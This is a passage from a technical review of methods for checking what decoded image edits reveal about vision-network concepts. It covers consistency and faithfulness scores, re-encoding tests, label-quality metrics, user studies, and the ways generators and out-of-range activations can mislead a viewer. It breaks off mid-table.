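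Both effects may be present, and the score cannot separate them because it relies on f, the same network used in training. The loss optimises the pictures for f, and the predictor g reads f's hidden layers and learns to imitate its output. When Parekh and colleagues trained g on the true labels instead, its accuracy hardly changed, but faithfulness fell from 0.146 to 0.076, possibly because g then agreed less closely with f.

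A better test would use a classifier that was not used in training, as *FeatInv* did when it classified its reconstructions with other networks. FeatInv's decoder preserved the class in most pictures without a classifier loss, but its input is a whole feature map, with about 100,000 numbers for a ResNet50, while VisCoIN's concept activations for a bird contain 2,304. VisCoIN may need the loss to select which few details to keep.

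On faces, replacing StyleGAN2 with ProgressiveGAN raised faithfulness from 0.171 to 0.37, possibly because ProgressiveGAN makes stronger edits. A generator may therefore score higher because it changes more of the picture, even if the concepts are no more relevant.

### Consistency across images

To measure consistency, Parekh and colleagues take the 100 photographs that most activate a concept among the classes for which it is relevant. They generate two pictures from each, one with the concept's activation set to zero and one with it set to λ times its highest value among the 100. They then train a linear classifier on activations from a middle layer of f, averaged over positions, to tell the two groups apart. The consistency score is this classifier's accuracy on pictures made in the same way from test photographs. A single boundary can separate the groups if the concept changes every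 image in a similar way, but accuracy stays closer to the 50% expected from guessing if its effects differ from image to image.

| Dataset | FLINT, λ = 2 / λ = 3 | FLAEM, λ = 2 / λ = 3 | VisCoIN, λ = 2 / λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 82.6% / 83.4% | 57.0% / 59.5% | 85.5% / 90.9% |
| CUB-200 | 72.6% / 76.4% | 55.6% / 56.7% | 85.0% / 93.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 70.0% / 77.3% | 54.9% / 55.2% | 82.7% / 91.6% |

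VisCoIN's concepts also varied less than FLINT's. On birds at λ = 2, the standard deviation across concepts was 8.4 percentage points for VisCoIN and 18 for FLINT.

In this test, λ multiplies the highest activation in the group instead of each photograph's own. If the highest activation is 5, a photograph with an activation of 1 goes to 10 at λ = 2, instead of 2. Many edits are therefore stronger than those a viewer would see at λ = 2, and they could include artefacts that appear only at high activations. If the artefacts look similar in every picture, they make the two groups easier to separate. The rise in accuracy from λ = 2 to λ = 3 could therefore come from a clearer display of the concept or from a stronger artefact.

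A consistent change can also combine several properties. One of VisCoIN's face concepts increased both squinting and the beard, and a concept from the ProgressiveGAN version controlled both smiling and long hair. If the two properties always change together, the linear classifier can still separate the pictures perfectly.

#### The version with bird parts

A second version of the test relates the change to properties that people have labelled. Parekh and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the 312 bird-part annotations that come with CUB-200. They applied it to images with the concept set to zero and to three times its highest activation. For each annotation, they calculated the share of images in which the predicted probability rose by more than a threshold. The concept's score is the highest of these shares. If raising a concept increases the probability of "red eye" by more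 than the threshold in 14 of 20 images, and no other annotation has a higher share, the score is 70%.

| Required rise in probability | VisCoIN | FLINT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| 0.1 | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| 0.2 | 41.7% | 18.8% |

This is better evidence of a recognisable change than the first test, because a green cast is less likely to increase the probability of a particular part. However, choosing the best of 312 parts on the same images tends to inflate the scores, since some probabilities will rise by chance. The part predictor may also work poorly on FLINT's blurred birds. Even for VisCoIN, an average concept raises the probability of its best part by more than 0.2 in fewer than half of the images, so not every concept and photograph produces changes as strong and easy to name as those in the published examples.

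### Re-encoding edited sparse features

Neither of these tests measures whether the edited concept itself becomes more active in the new picture. Gu and colleagues measure this for RecSAEI, their method of editing sparse features in patch tokens. They pass the decoded picture through the vision network and the sparse autoencoder again, and subtract the activation for the picture decoded without an edit, because decoding alone can change the activation.

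For patch features, they use λ = 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the responses for one feature and photograph are −3, −1, 0, 2 and 1. All four edits have moved the activation in the intended direction, so direction correctness is 100%. The series is not monotonic, because the response falls from 2 to 1 at the end. Strength correlation, which compares the order of the responses with the order of the λ values, is 0.9. The published results are:

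| Target | Direction correctness | Monotonic series | Average strength correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch features | 64.4% | 63.1% | 0.71 |
| [CLS] features | 87.0% | 73.9% | 0.93 |

For patch features, direction correctness is 64.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, but the failures do not seem to be random. A series rises at every step only if all four of its edits succeed. If edits succeeded independently at the 64.4% rate, about 17% of series (0.644⁴) would rise at every step, but 63.1% do. This suggests that editing works well for some combinations of feature and photograph and almost never for others. A researcher can therefore learn a good deal by re-encoding the pictures of the feature under study.

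Gu and colleagues attribute the better results for [CLS] features to the complementary signals of the many patch features used in each edit. The [CLS] method also uses the target's gradient to choose a direction that should raise the target, whereas the patch method moves along a fixed feature direction regardless of the photograph. And because a [CLS] feature summarises the whole image, it may be less sensitive to small errors at particular positions.

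#### What a wrong response may mean

In about a third of the patch cases, the activation did not move as intended. The formula counts an unchanged activation as a failure, so in some of these cases the activation may not have moved at all. For example, if decoding has already removed a faint feature, its activation may be zero in the unedited picture, in which case the edits with λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 cannot lower it further.

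A true reversal probably arises after the edit. In a basic sparse autoencoder, the edit changes the feature's input to the ReLU by (λ − 1) z (eₖ · wₖ), where eₖ is the feature's row in the encoder matrix and wₖ is its feature direction. If these vectors point in broadly the same direction, the activation first moves as intended, so the reversal must come from the network's last layer, the image decoder or the second encoding.

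The image decoder is an obvious possible cause. Given a combination of tokens that no photograph has, it may distort the spots instead of adding more. The feature could then have a clear meaning that the picture doesn't show.

A feature's effect on the image may also differ from what activates the feature. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of sparse features inside diffusion models, argues that steering reveals a feature's downstream effects and not what activates it. One of its features responded to diagonal compositions. Images optimised to activate the feature had clear diagonal strokes, but images generated while steering it had no consistent diagonal structure. Something similar could happen in a recognition network. If a feature fires at the edges of dark spots, adding its direction to every selected patch might make the bird's whole breast dark, which would leave fewer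 edges and activate the feature less. A viewer who named the feature "dark plumage" would be right about the edit's effect but wrong about when the feature is active.

The sparse autoencoder may also contribute to the imperfect agreement, since some of its entries may not correspond to any stable property of images. Gu and colleagues see this agreement as a limitation of both the sparse autoencoders and the image decoders, and propose using it as a training signal for both.

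### Sparse steering compared with the plain gradient

For [CLS] features, Gu and colleagues measured the response before decoding and after re-encoding, which shows how much of it remains in the decoded image. They tested two editing methods on 128 features from a collection of bird photographs, with five images per feature. One method moved the patch tokens along the plain gradient of the target feature, and the other used a combination of patch-feature directions. At each strength s, both methods changed the same patches by the same total amount.

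| Strength s | Method | Response before decoding | Response after re-encoding | Image change (MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Plain gradient | +180.9 | +28.7 | 0.0046 |
| 0.01 | 256 patch features | +50.7 | +12.6 | 0.00004 |
| 0.03 | Plain gradient | +342.5 | −18.5 | 0.055 |
| 0.03 | 256 patch features | +99.8 | +33.9 | 0.0003 |

At s = 0.03, the plain gradient lowers the target response in the re-encoded picture, even though it raises the response strongly and looks far superior before decoding. The pictures start to collapse above s = 0.01, and the target response deteriorates with them. With patch features, the response rises almost steadily up to a strength of about 0.2 and reaches a higher peak.

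At s = 0.01, the plain gradient still produces a larger response after re-encoding than the patch features do. It is fairer to compare edits with similar effects. The gradient raises the target by 28.7 at s = 0.01, and the patch features raise it by 33.9 at s = 0.03, but the gradient changes the image about 14 times as much in squared pixel error. However, only about a third of the patch features' internal response remains after decoding at s = 0.03, so the picture shows a weakened version of the edit.

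#### How selective the edits are

Small combinations of patch features are not very selective, which Gu and colleagues attribute partly to the dominant "Elsewhere" feature. Edits that use more than about 32 patch features are more selective than edits that use the plain gradient. This remains true at strengths that give roughly equal target responses (0.01 for the patch features and 0.003 for the gradient).

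Edits that lower a feature separate it more clearly from the other [CLS] features as they get stronger. Edits that raise a feature are most selective at strengths up to about 0.03, and beyond that they increasingly change other features too. Gu and colleagues attribute this to strong edits moving the representation outside the training distribution. Neukirch and colleagues similarly explain that lowering a concept worked better than raising it in FeatInv because raising it can make the feature vector larger than any the decoder has seen.

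Gu and colleagues also tried editing along the difference between the average features of images with high and low target activation. Moving in this direction barely changed the target, and selectivity stayed close to 1. The two groups of images presumably differ in many other properties, and the average difference includes all of them.

### Requiring a changed decision and a moved concept

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) present DiDAE in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. The system edits one concept in a frozen vision network's representation and decodes the result with a diffusion model. They count an edit as verified only if the decoded image changes a classifier's decision and re-encoding it shows that the intended concept moved in the requested direction.

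In one experiment, researchers selected training photographs so that a jet of water became a misleading cue for telling fireboats from lifeboats. They then searched a dictionary of 6,144 CLIP concepts for those that affected the trained classifier. A linear approximation of the classifier predicted that editing the water-jet concept would change 444 decisions. When the edits were decoded into images, 109 decisions changed, and in 92 of these cases the concept had also moved as intended. A concept automatically labeled "hertfordshire" ranked second, with 309 predicted changes, but only 4 passed both checks. Without the decoded images, it would have seemed to be one of the classifier's main cues.

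The test partly guards against patterns that fool a single network, because the boat classifier uses DINOv3's features while the concepts and the re-encoding come from CLIP. A pattern has to affect both networks, but it could do so without being meaningful to people. Bender and colleagues warn that adversarial edits which transfer between networks can score well on common measures of counterfactual quality.

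They therefore give more weight to whether training on the edited pictures improves the classifier's accuracy on real photographs. A person marks the concepts the classifier should not rely on, and the classifier then trains on the edited pictures with the original labels. Its accuracy should improve only if the edits changed something that also occurs in real photographs. For the boats, accuracy averaged over the groups with and without water jets rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. This test is more independent than judging the edits with a classifier that helped to train the image decoder, though the result also depends on the person's choice of concepts.

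The re-encoding part of the test checks only which direction the target moves. It doesn't require the target to move a minimum distance or limit what else may change. In another experiment, a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on rail tracks, and 40 edits of the tracks concept passed. Many of these edits recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails.

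## Whether the decoded changes help in naming a concept

Re-encoding an edited picture can show that the network responds to it as intended, but a viewer may still give the concept the wrong name. To test a name, an observer must apply it to images that were not used to choose it.

### What makes a name correct

Meissen and colleagues at Microsoft Research call a description faithful if the concept's activation is high in images that fit the description and low in images that don't. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, similarly require an explanation to approximate the function that turns an image into an activation. By this standard, an explanation is good if an observer can use it to predict the concept's activation in unseen images, so a set of example images can explain a concept as well as a phrase can.

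A name can be too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine testing a unit that responds to pets on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the name, and precision is the share of images fitting the name that activate the unit.

| Name | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

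A concept's name should be tested for both recall and precision, because recall alone cannot separate "pet" from "animal" and precision alone cannot separate "pet" from "dog". Researchers often ask people whether a concept's top-activating images fit its name, which measures only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a correct name's labels, or by adding as many wrong ones. Only five measures reliably gave lower scores in both cases, including correlation and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

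Similarity scores have the same weakness as recall. A common score is the average CLIP similarity between a description and the images that most activate the concept. It ignores all other images, so a description does not score lower for also fitting images in which the concept is inactive. CLIP may also miss the details that distinguish one bird feature from another.

Gu and colleagues compared descriptions that a language model wrote from different kinds of evidence about 200 bird features. The share of correct predictions about new photographs ranged from 62.9% to 67.3%, but the CLIP score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 and was highest for the least useful descriptions. A second common score uses a detector to find the region that fits the description, then measures its overlap with the region where the feature is active. This score ranged only from 0.232 to 0.248 and did not consistently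 rise with better evidence.

### Naming from generated pairs

Meissen and colleagues tested whether counterfactual pairs lead to better names. They used three image collections: SynthFace (computer-rendered faces), Hancock (microscope images of head and neck cancers) and BigEarthNet (satellite images). For each collection, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that a vision network computes for whole images. The network was DINOv3 for faces and satellite images, and UNI2, a pathology network, for tissue.

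A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, then received images with and without the concept and proposed a short label. Labels improved with more images in all three collections. On faces, going from 1 to 24 samples raised the quality of GPT-4.1's labels from 48.2% to 60.9%. For tissue and satellite images, labels were better when the examples came from a wider range of activations, not only the strongest. The most strongly activating images may be poor examples for some features, such as one tissue feature that stood for pale staining but may have been most active on empty slides.

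#### The label-quality score

Meissen and colleagues score a label by giving GPT-4.1 up to 100 images in which the concept is active and 100 in which it is inactive, and asking it which ones fit the label. They call the resulting F1 score semantic label quality. Random guessing gives 50%. The published figures imply that they average F1 over the answers "present" and "absent", so a label that fits every image, such as "a face", would score 33%.

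The score penalizes labels less when they are only somewhat too broad. On average, a face feature is active in about 4% of images, since about 20 of the 512 features are active at once. If a label fits those images and an equal number of others, its precision across the whole collection is 50%. But those other images make up only about 4% of the images where the feature is inactive, so about 4 of the 100 inactive test images fit the label, and its measured precision is 96%. Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar problem with tests that include many strongly activating images.

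#### ConceptDecoder

Meissen and colleagues generate the pairs with ConceptDecoder, a diffusion model conditioned on the vision network's vector for the whole image. They move the vector along the concept's direction until its projection onto that direction reaches a chosen target, instead of multiplying the concept's activation by λ. They do this once with a high target and once with a low one, and decode both vectors.

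The face and satellite decoders each took about 3.5 days to train on four A100 GPUs. For tissue, the researchers used an existing diffusion model, PixCell-256. When they decoded unaltered vectors into images and re-encoded those images, the average cosine similarity between the new and original vectors was 0.75 for faces and 0.84 for satellite images.

They compared these pairs with real images without the concept, chosen in several ways. Some were picked at random. Others were found by lowering the concept's activation in a vector and retrieving the real image with the most similar vector or the most similar set of concept activations. The table gives the average label quality in per cent. GPT-4.1 judged all the labels, including those written by Qwen3, a smaller model with open weights.

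| Images without the concept | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3 | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest by concept activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest by vector | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated pairs | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Generated pairs gave the best labels only on faces and only with GPT-4.1, where they beat random images by 1.3 points. Meissen and colleagues calculate that differences above 0.6 points are statistically significant for faces, assuming five evaluation runs per method. With one run each, the same formula gives a threshold of about 1.3 points, roughly the size of this small advantage. For tissue and satellite images, generated pairs gave worse labels than showing only images with the concept.

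The nearest real images also did poorly. Meissen and colleagues conclude that few real images differ only in the target concept. A nearby image probably differs in several other ways, and the language model might name any of them. Random images differ in even more ways, but over many examples only the target concept consistently separates the two groups.

#### Glasses and open water

Meissen and colleagues explain the differences between collections by the kinds of concept they contain. Many face concepts are local additions. An image decoder can remove a pair of glasses without changing the rest of the face, so the glasses are the only difference between the two images. Tissue and satellite concepts are often global, such as "dense cellular architecture" or "open water". If a satellite image shows only sea, removing the water means replacing the whole image, and it is unclear what should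 take its place. The decoder might draw fields or a town, and the language model would then receive two images that differ in many ways.

The satellite decoder matched its input vectors at least as closely as the face decoder did, so a poor match on unaltered images is unlikely to explain the worse satellite labels. Generated pairs helped GPT-4.1 but not Qwen3 on the same faces, which the kind of concept cannot explain, so the benefit also seems to depend on how well the language model interprets synthetic images.

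Scores differed widely between concepts. Of the 512 face features, 116 had labels scoring above 75% with both random images and generated pairs. Another 54 scored above 75% only with generated pairs, and 60 only with random images. For more than half of the features, neither method produced a label that scored this high. Choosing the better label for each feature raised the average to 72.1%, although some of this gain comes from selecting the higher of two noisy scores.

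#### The check against labelled concepts

To check the score itself, Meissen and colleagues trained linear classifiers for 14 labelled face attributes, such as eyeglasses and beards, and used the classifiers' directions as concepts. The true names scored 88.2%, labels from generated pairs 87.5%, and labels from random images 85.2%. The method can therefore recover names nearly as predictive as the true ones when the concept is well defined.

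But predictive labels are not always correct. With random images, the language model labelled "red lipstick" as "Dark/Black Lipstick" and "dark hair" as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". Meissen and colleagues show how a wrong label can score well. If a concept tracks its true property with an F1 of φ, and a wrong label agrees with that property at rate c, the wrong label scores approximately c × φ. With φ = 0.95 and c = 0.9, it scores about 0.86. A correct label would get the same score if its concept tracked its property less well, with φ = 0.86.

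### Choosing between two similar photographs

Gu and colleagues use a test in which an observer sees two similar photographs and must decide which activates a feature more. A name such as "bird" doesn't help the observer decide if both photographs show birds, so the test makes it harder to mistake a related property for the right one.

The editing method, RecSAEI, was tested on four image collections and two vision networks. For each of the eight combinations, the test used 1,000 randomly chosen features, after excluding those that were active too often, hardly ever, or mainly in the background. Each feature had five pairs of photographs, or 5,000 pairs per combination. The photographs in each pair were more similar in the network's representation than 99% of random pairs, but the feature was less than 15% as active in one as in the other.

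The observer, the language model GPT-5.6-Terra, received either a written description of the feature or a set of images that explained it. The same model had written the description after seeing top-activating images. The decoded images showed top-activating photographs with the feature reduced and increased. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Collection and network | Description | Top images | Top + decoded | Top + low | Top + low + decoded |
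|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8% | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB-200, DINOv3 | 59.0% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB-200, SigLIP 2 | 59.1% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Stanford Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5% | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Stanford Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
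| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

Adding photographs with low activation to the top images raised accuracy by an average of 5 points. Adding decoded images to the top images raised it by 0.8 points, and adding decoded images to both kinds of photograph raised it by 1 point. Low-activation photographs are also much easier to obtain, since they require no image decoder. The conditions used different numbers of images, so some of each gain may come from seeing more examples.

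The decoded images still seem to add information that the photographs lack, because they improved the result in all six combinations with birds or cars, whether or not low-activation photographs were present. For one bird feature, the photographs suggested pale tail feathers, the tail's pose or flight. Increasing the feature in the decoded images turned the tail white, which pointed to colour.

With DINOv3 on ImageNet, decoded images lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when added to top images and by 0.7 points when low-activation photographs were also present. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's broader categories make the more active photograph easier to identify, which explains a small gain but not a loss. The loss may come from the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructed DINOv3's activations less accurately on ImageNet than on the other collections, so its feature directions may produce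 misleading changes. The 0.4-point gain with SigLIP 2 is too small to be convincing because an accuracy of about 74% on 5,000 pairs has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points.

#### From pictures to words

In a smaller test with 200 bird features, Gu and colleagues had the language model write a description from each set of images, then used only the description to make the predictions. Adding decoded images to the top images raised accuracy from 62.9% to 64.7%. When low-activation photographs were also available, accuracy was 67.3% without the decoded images and 67.1% with them. An observer who saw all the images directly reached 72.9%.

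Decoded images can help an observer recognise a feature without leading to a better name. Gu and colleagues suggest that one short sentence cannot describe everything the images show. If so, the images themselves would be a better explanation than a label.

### Steering a language model without an image decoder

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando and colleagues use interventions to name features without generating an image. They work with the vision networks inside Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two language models that accept images. They give the vision network a plain white image and add a multiple of one feature direction to its activations at every position. The language model then describes what it "sees". Each name takes one short run of the model and doesn't require collecting photographs or training an image decoder. But the method does require a language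 model trained to take the vision network's output as input.

To test a description, the researchers used it as a prompt for Stable Diffusion. They then calculated the probability that one of the generated images activated the feature more than a random photograph did, where 0.5 is chance. For comparison, the language model also wrote descriptions from five top-activating images with heatmaps, both with and without steering.

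| Vision network and layer | Steering a white image | Top images | Top images with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

Steering alone gave worse names than top images, but combining the two gave the best names, just as decoded pictures were most useful alongside photographs. However, the test favours narrow names. If a feature responded to all pets, images generated from the name "cat" would still activate it, so "cat" would score well. Oikarinen and colleagues warn of this bias in tests that rely on generated images.

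Steering can prevent a language model from naming an animal when the feature responds to the background around it. For one feature, the top images led to the name "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, tangled branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active region. For 125 of these, steering led to a description of the background, while top images with heatmaps led to a description of an animal. Hiding the inactive patches reduced this number to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3, so much of the problem can be avoided without steering. The rate among all features is probably lower, because these 300 were selected for large differences between the methods.

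A language model, like an image generator, can add content of its own. Without steering, the largest version of Gemma 3 described the white image as a stylised bird in flight, while two smaller versions correctly called it blank. The names still depend on the features. When Ferrando and colleagues replaced the feature directions with random ones of the same length, the score fell from 0.691 to 0.439 on a sample of 1,000 features.

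Nobody appears to have compared this method with decoded pictures for the same features. Such a comparison could show whether the benefit comes from the picture or from the intervention itself.

### Tests with people

Few studies have tested decoded changes on people. The most informative is *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022). The researchers created two kinds of abstract animal out of blocks, which differed mainly in leg position. In the training images, colour and block shape were also related to the kind of animal, while background and posture were not. The classifier was an invertible network, which can be run backwards from features to an image, so it needed no separate decoder that could add errors.

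The study recruited 240 people and kept answers from 192. One group saw series of decoded images in which the features moved along the direction that changes the classifier's decision. Another saw ordinary images sorted by the classifier's output. A third saw example images for five automatically discovered concepts, with the relevant regions highlighted. Participants then judged whether each attribute mattered to the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

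| Attribute | Decoded changes | Sorted images | Highlighted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All attributes | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, decoded changes were not significantly better than sorted images (p = 0.44). The decoded changes helped people notice the legs and the colour, but also made them more likely to believe that the background mattered. The background changed by only 0.045 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Yet 21 participants noticed the background change, and 12 of them concluded that it mattered. Even an exact inverse can therefore mislead a viewer if it also shows a small accompanying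 change.

People shown the highlighted concepts did worse than guessing. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting could not separate them. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the classifier's output, which made them poor evidence of relevance however they were displayed. Sixt and colleagues did not decode changes to these concepts or ask anyone to name them, so the study doesn't directly compare the two ways of displaying a concept.

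Other studies bear less directly on naming. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of papers that had tested image counterfactuals on users. One of these, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), found that people learned to distinguish bird species better with counterfactuals, but it made them by swapping regions between real photographs, without a generator. For *DiG-IN* (2023), 30 volunteers compared two methods of changing an image from one class to another with a diffusion model. The StylEx participants did describe individual changes in words, and mostly agreed, but those changes came from the generator's coordinates.

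No published study appears to have tested whether people name a vision network's own concepts more accurately after seeing decoded changes to them. Parekh and colleagues named VisCoIN's concepts themselves. They propose a human study comparing written descriptions with visualisations, and point out that a fair comparison would need both for the same concept dictionary and network.

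## The inference from a visible change to a concept's meaning

A researcher raises the activation of concept k, sees spots spread over a bird's breast, and names the concept "spots". The argument behind the name is that raising k made property P appear, so k stands for P. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The network could produce the edited activations from some photograph.
2. The image decoder can draw P, and it doesn't add whatever usually accompanies P.
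3. The visible change is a single property.
4. The change comes from the concept, and not from moving in a straight line through the latent space.

Any of these four can fail while the picture still looks convincing. Even if all four hold, the picture shows what the concept adds to an image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* points out that, in diffusion models, this can differ from what activates the concept.

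### Edits outside the normal range

Editing often produces activations that no input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. A point that takes its first coordinate from the disc's rightmost point and its second from the topmost point lies √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r from the centre. This is outside the disc, although each coordinate occurs in the class. They also measured a shift away from natural activations for three common methods, including sparse autoencoders.

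Keeping each concept's activation below the highest value it reaches in photographs is therefore only a sensible minimum. Multiplying activations by a fixed λ does not ensure even that. If a concept never exceeds 8 in photographs, λ = 4 turns an activation of 1.5 into 6, which is within the range, but turns 3 into 12, which is far outside it. Parekh and colleagues set VisCoIN's limit, a λ of 3 or 4, by looking at the pictures. This works only if excessive edits look wrong, and a generator trained to produce realistic images can make them look realistic.

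In *FeatInv*, lowering a concept works better than raising it, perhaps because raising it makes the feature vector unusually long. Suppose the concept's part of the vector has length 3 and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 4, so the whole vector has length 5. Multiplying the concept's part by λ = 0.25 shortens the whole vector to 4.1, and λ = 3 lengthens it to 9.8. But a short vector can also be unnatural, and a bird's feature map with the beak concept almost removed may be as unlike any photograph's feature map as one with the concept tripled. Lowering a concept also reveals only what the photograph already contains.

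Grant and colleagues call a deviation from the normal range harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave unused. For example, suppose the red-eye concept's activation z never exceeds 5 in photographs, and a later unit computes ReLU(z − 6), which is therefore always zero for photographs. If λ = 4 raises z from 2 to 8, the unit outputs 2 and might turn the whole head red. The viewer would then name the concept "red head". In VisCoIN and FeatInv, the edited activations go directly to the translator or the image decoder, so the unused pathway would be in one of those components. In RecSAEI, the edited activations also pass through the last layer of the vision network, which could contain the pathway too.

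Grant and colleagues partly remedy this by adding a training loss that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. In a language model, the loss reduced this deviation without making the intervention less accurate. An easier safeguard for decoded pictures is to name a concept only from changes that are already visible at activations that real photographs produce.

### What the generator adds and what it cannot draw

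Generators readily add the attributes an object usually has. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a diffusion model received prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, and made all three red. Suppressing the model's feature for red corrected only a minority of the images. Most came out in the requested colour only when the researchers also suppressed three associated features that kept restoring the red. If a recognition network had a concept for only the shape of stop signs, a generator like this one would probably still draw a red sign, and a viewer might mistakenly include the colour in the concept's name.

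A formula from Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes it possible to calculate such an effect. They generate images that activate a sparse feature of DINOv3 while staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p(x). If s(x) is the feature's activation, the generated images should follow the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

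where β sets the strength and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 for squinting faces and 0 for all others. Suppose also that 10% of faces squint, and that 60% of squinting faces and 20% of the others have beards. Overall, 24% of faces have beards. Setting exp(β) to 81 raises the share of squinting faces to 90% and the share of bearded faces to 56%, although the feature does not respond to beards at all. A generator trained on other photographs has a different p(x), and would give a different share for the same feature.

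Editing a photograph limits this effect, because the unedited activations preserve much of the face. The generator's tendencies matter most where those activations contain little information. If they barely encode the chin, for example, the generator has to fill it in.

Research on reconstructing images from brain scans shows how far a generator's output can depart from its input. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) examined two methods that use diffusion models and concluded that their plausible images did not accurately reflect what people had seen. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, note that researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data by generating many images and selecting among them. They recommend comparing reconstructions with those from an uninformative signal to measure how much they depend on the brain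 data. The equivalent test for a concept is to replace its direction with a random one of the same length. If the random edits also make spots appear, the spots are poor evidence about the concept.

The opposite problem occurs when the generator cannot draw the property. The edit may then have no visible effect, or the generator may draw something else. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) gives the example of adding a moustache to a picture of a woman. The generator might fail to add it, or it might remove features associated with women until a moustache fits the face. A viewer who saw the second result would probably name the concept "masculine" instead of "moustache".

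One can partly test whether the generator can draw a property by decoding the unaltered activations of photographs that already have it. If a moustache disappears from these decoded pictures too, its absence from an edited picture is no evidence about the concept. The photographs should show the same kind of subject as the edited one, because a generator that draws facial hair well on men may be unable to draw it on women. C-VCE, for instance, could rarely add beards to women.

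### One property or two

One of VisCoIN's face concepts increases both squinting and the beard. Another, from the version that uses ProgressiveGAN, controls both smiling and long hair. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that a concept matches a human one and encodes nothing else, but argue that VisCoIN's pictures at least make such deviations easier to notice. That seems right, but the pictures do not show whether the classifier's concept, the translator or the generator links the two properties in each example.

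The classifier could have combined smiles and long hair because its only task was to tell young faces from old ones. If both features are more common in photographs labelled "young", a single number for both can predict the label nearly as well as two separate ones. VisCoIN may also combine them because it has only 64 concepts for faces and penalises large activations.

The translator is trained to reconstruct photographs, so it could combine properties that the concept keeps separate. For example, if most squinting faces in the training data have beards, adding some beard whenever the squint concept is active will improve the reconstruction on average.

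The generator could have the same effect. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) found that the directions for different facial attributes in a GAN's latent space are often not at right angles, and explained this by correlations in the data. If the directions for squinting and beards have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a step of length 1 towards squinting is also a step of 0.6 towards a beard.

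In methods that edit the network's activations, the choice of direction can also introduce a second property. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish the direction along which a network writes a concept into its activations from the direction that reads it out. Suppose an activation vector is

x = αs + βd

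where α is the strength of the concept, s = (1, 1) is its writing direction, and β is the strength of some unrelated property with direction d = (0, 1). The reading direction w = (1, 0) recovers α, because w · s = 1 and w · d = 0. For α = 2 and β = 1, x is (2, 3). Adding s gives (3, 4), which raises α to 3 and leaves β at 1. Adding w gives (3, 3), which also raises α to 3 but lowers β to 0. A picture decoded from (3, 3) would therefore show two changes, even with a perfect decoder.

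A sparse autoencoder learns separate directions for reading a feature and for writing it, and an intervention uses the writing direction, called the feature direction. Maksudov and colleagues instead edited X-rays along the direction of a linear classifier, which is a reading direction.

#### Tests that would separate the explanations

Three experiments could help to explain the concept that changes both squinting and beards:

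| Test | If the concept covers both properties | If the translator or generator adds the beard |
|---|---|---|
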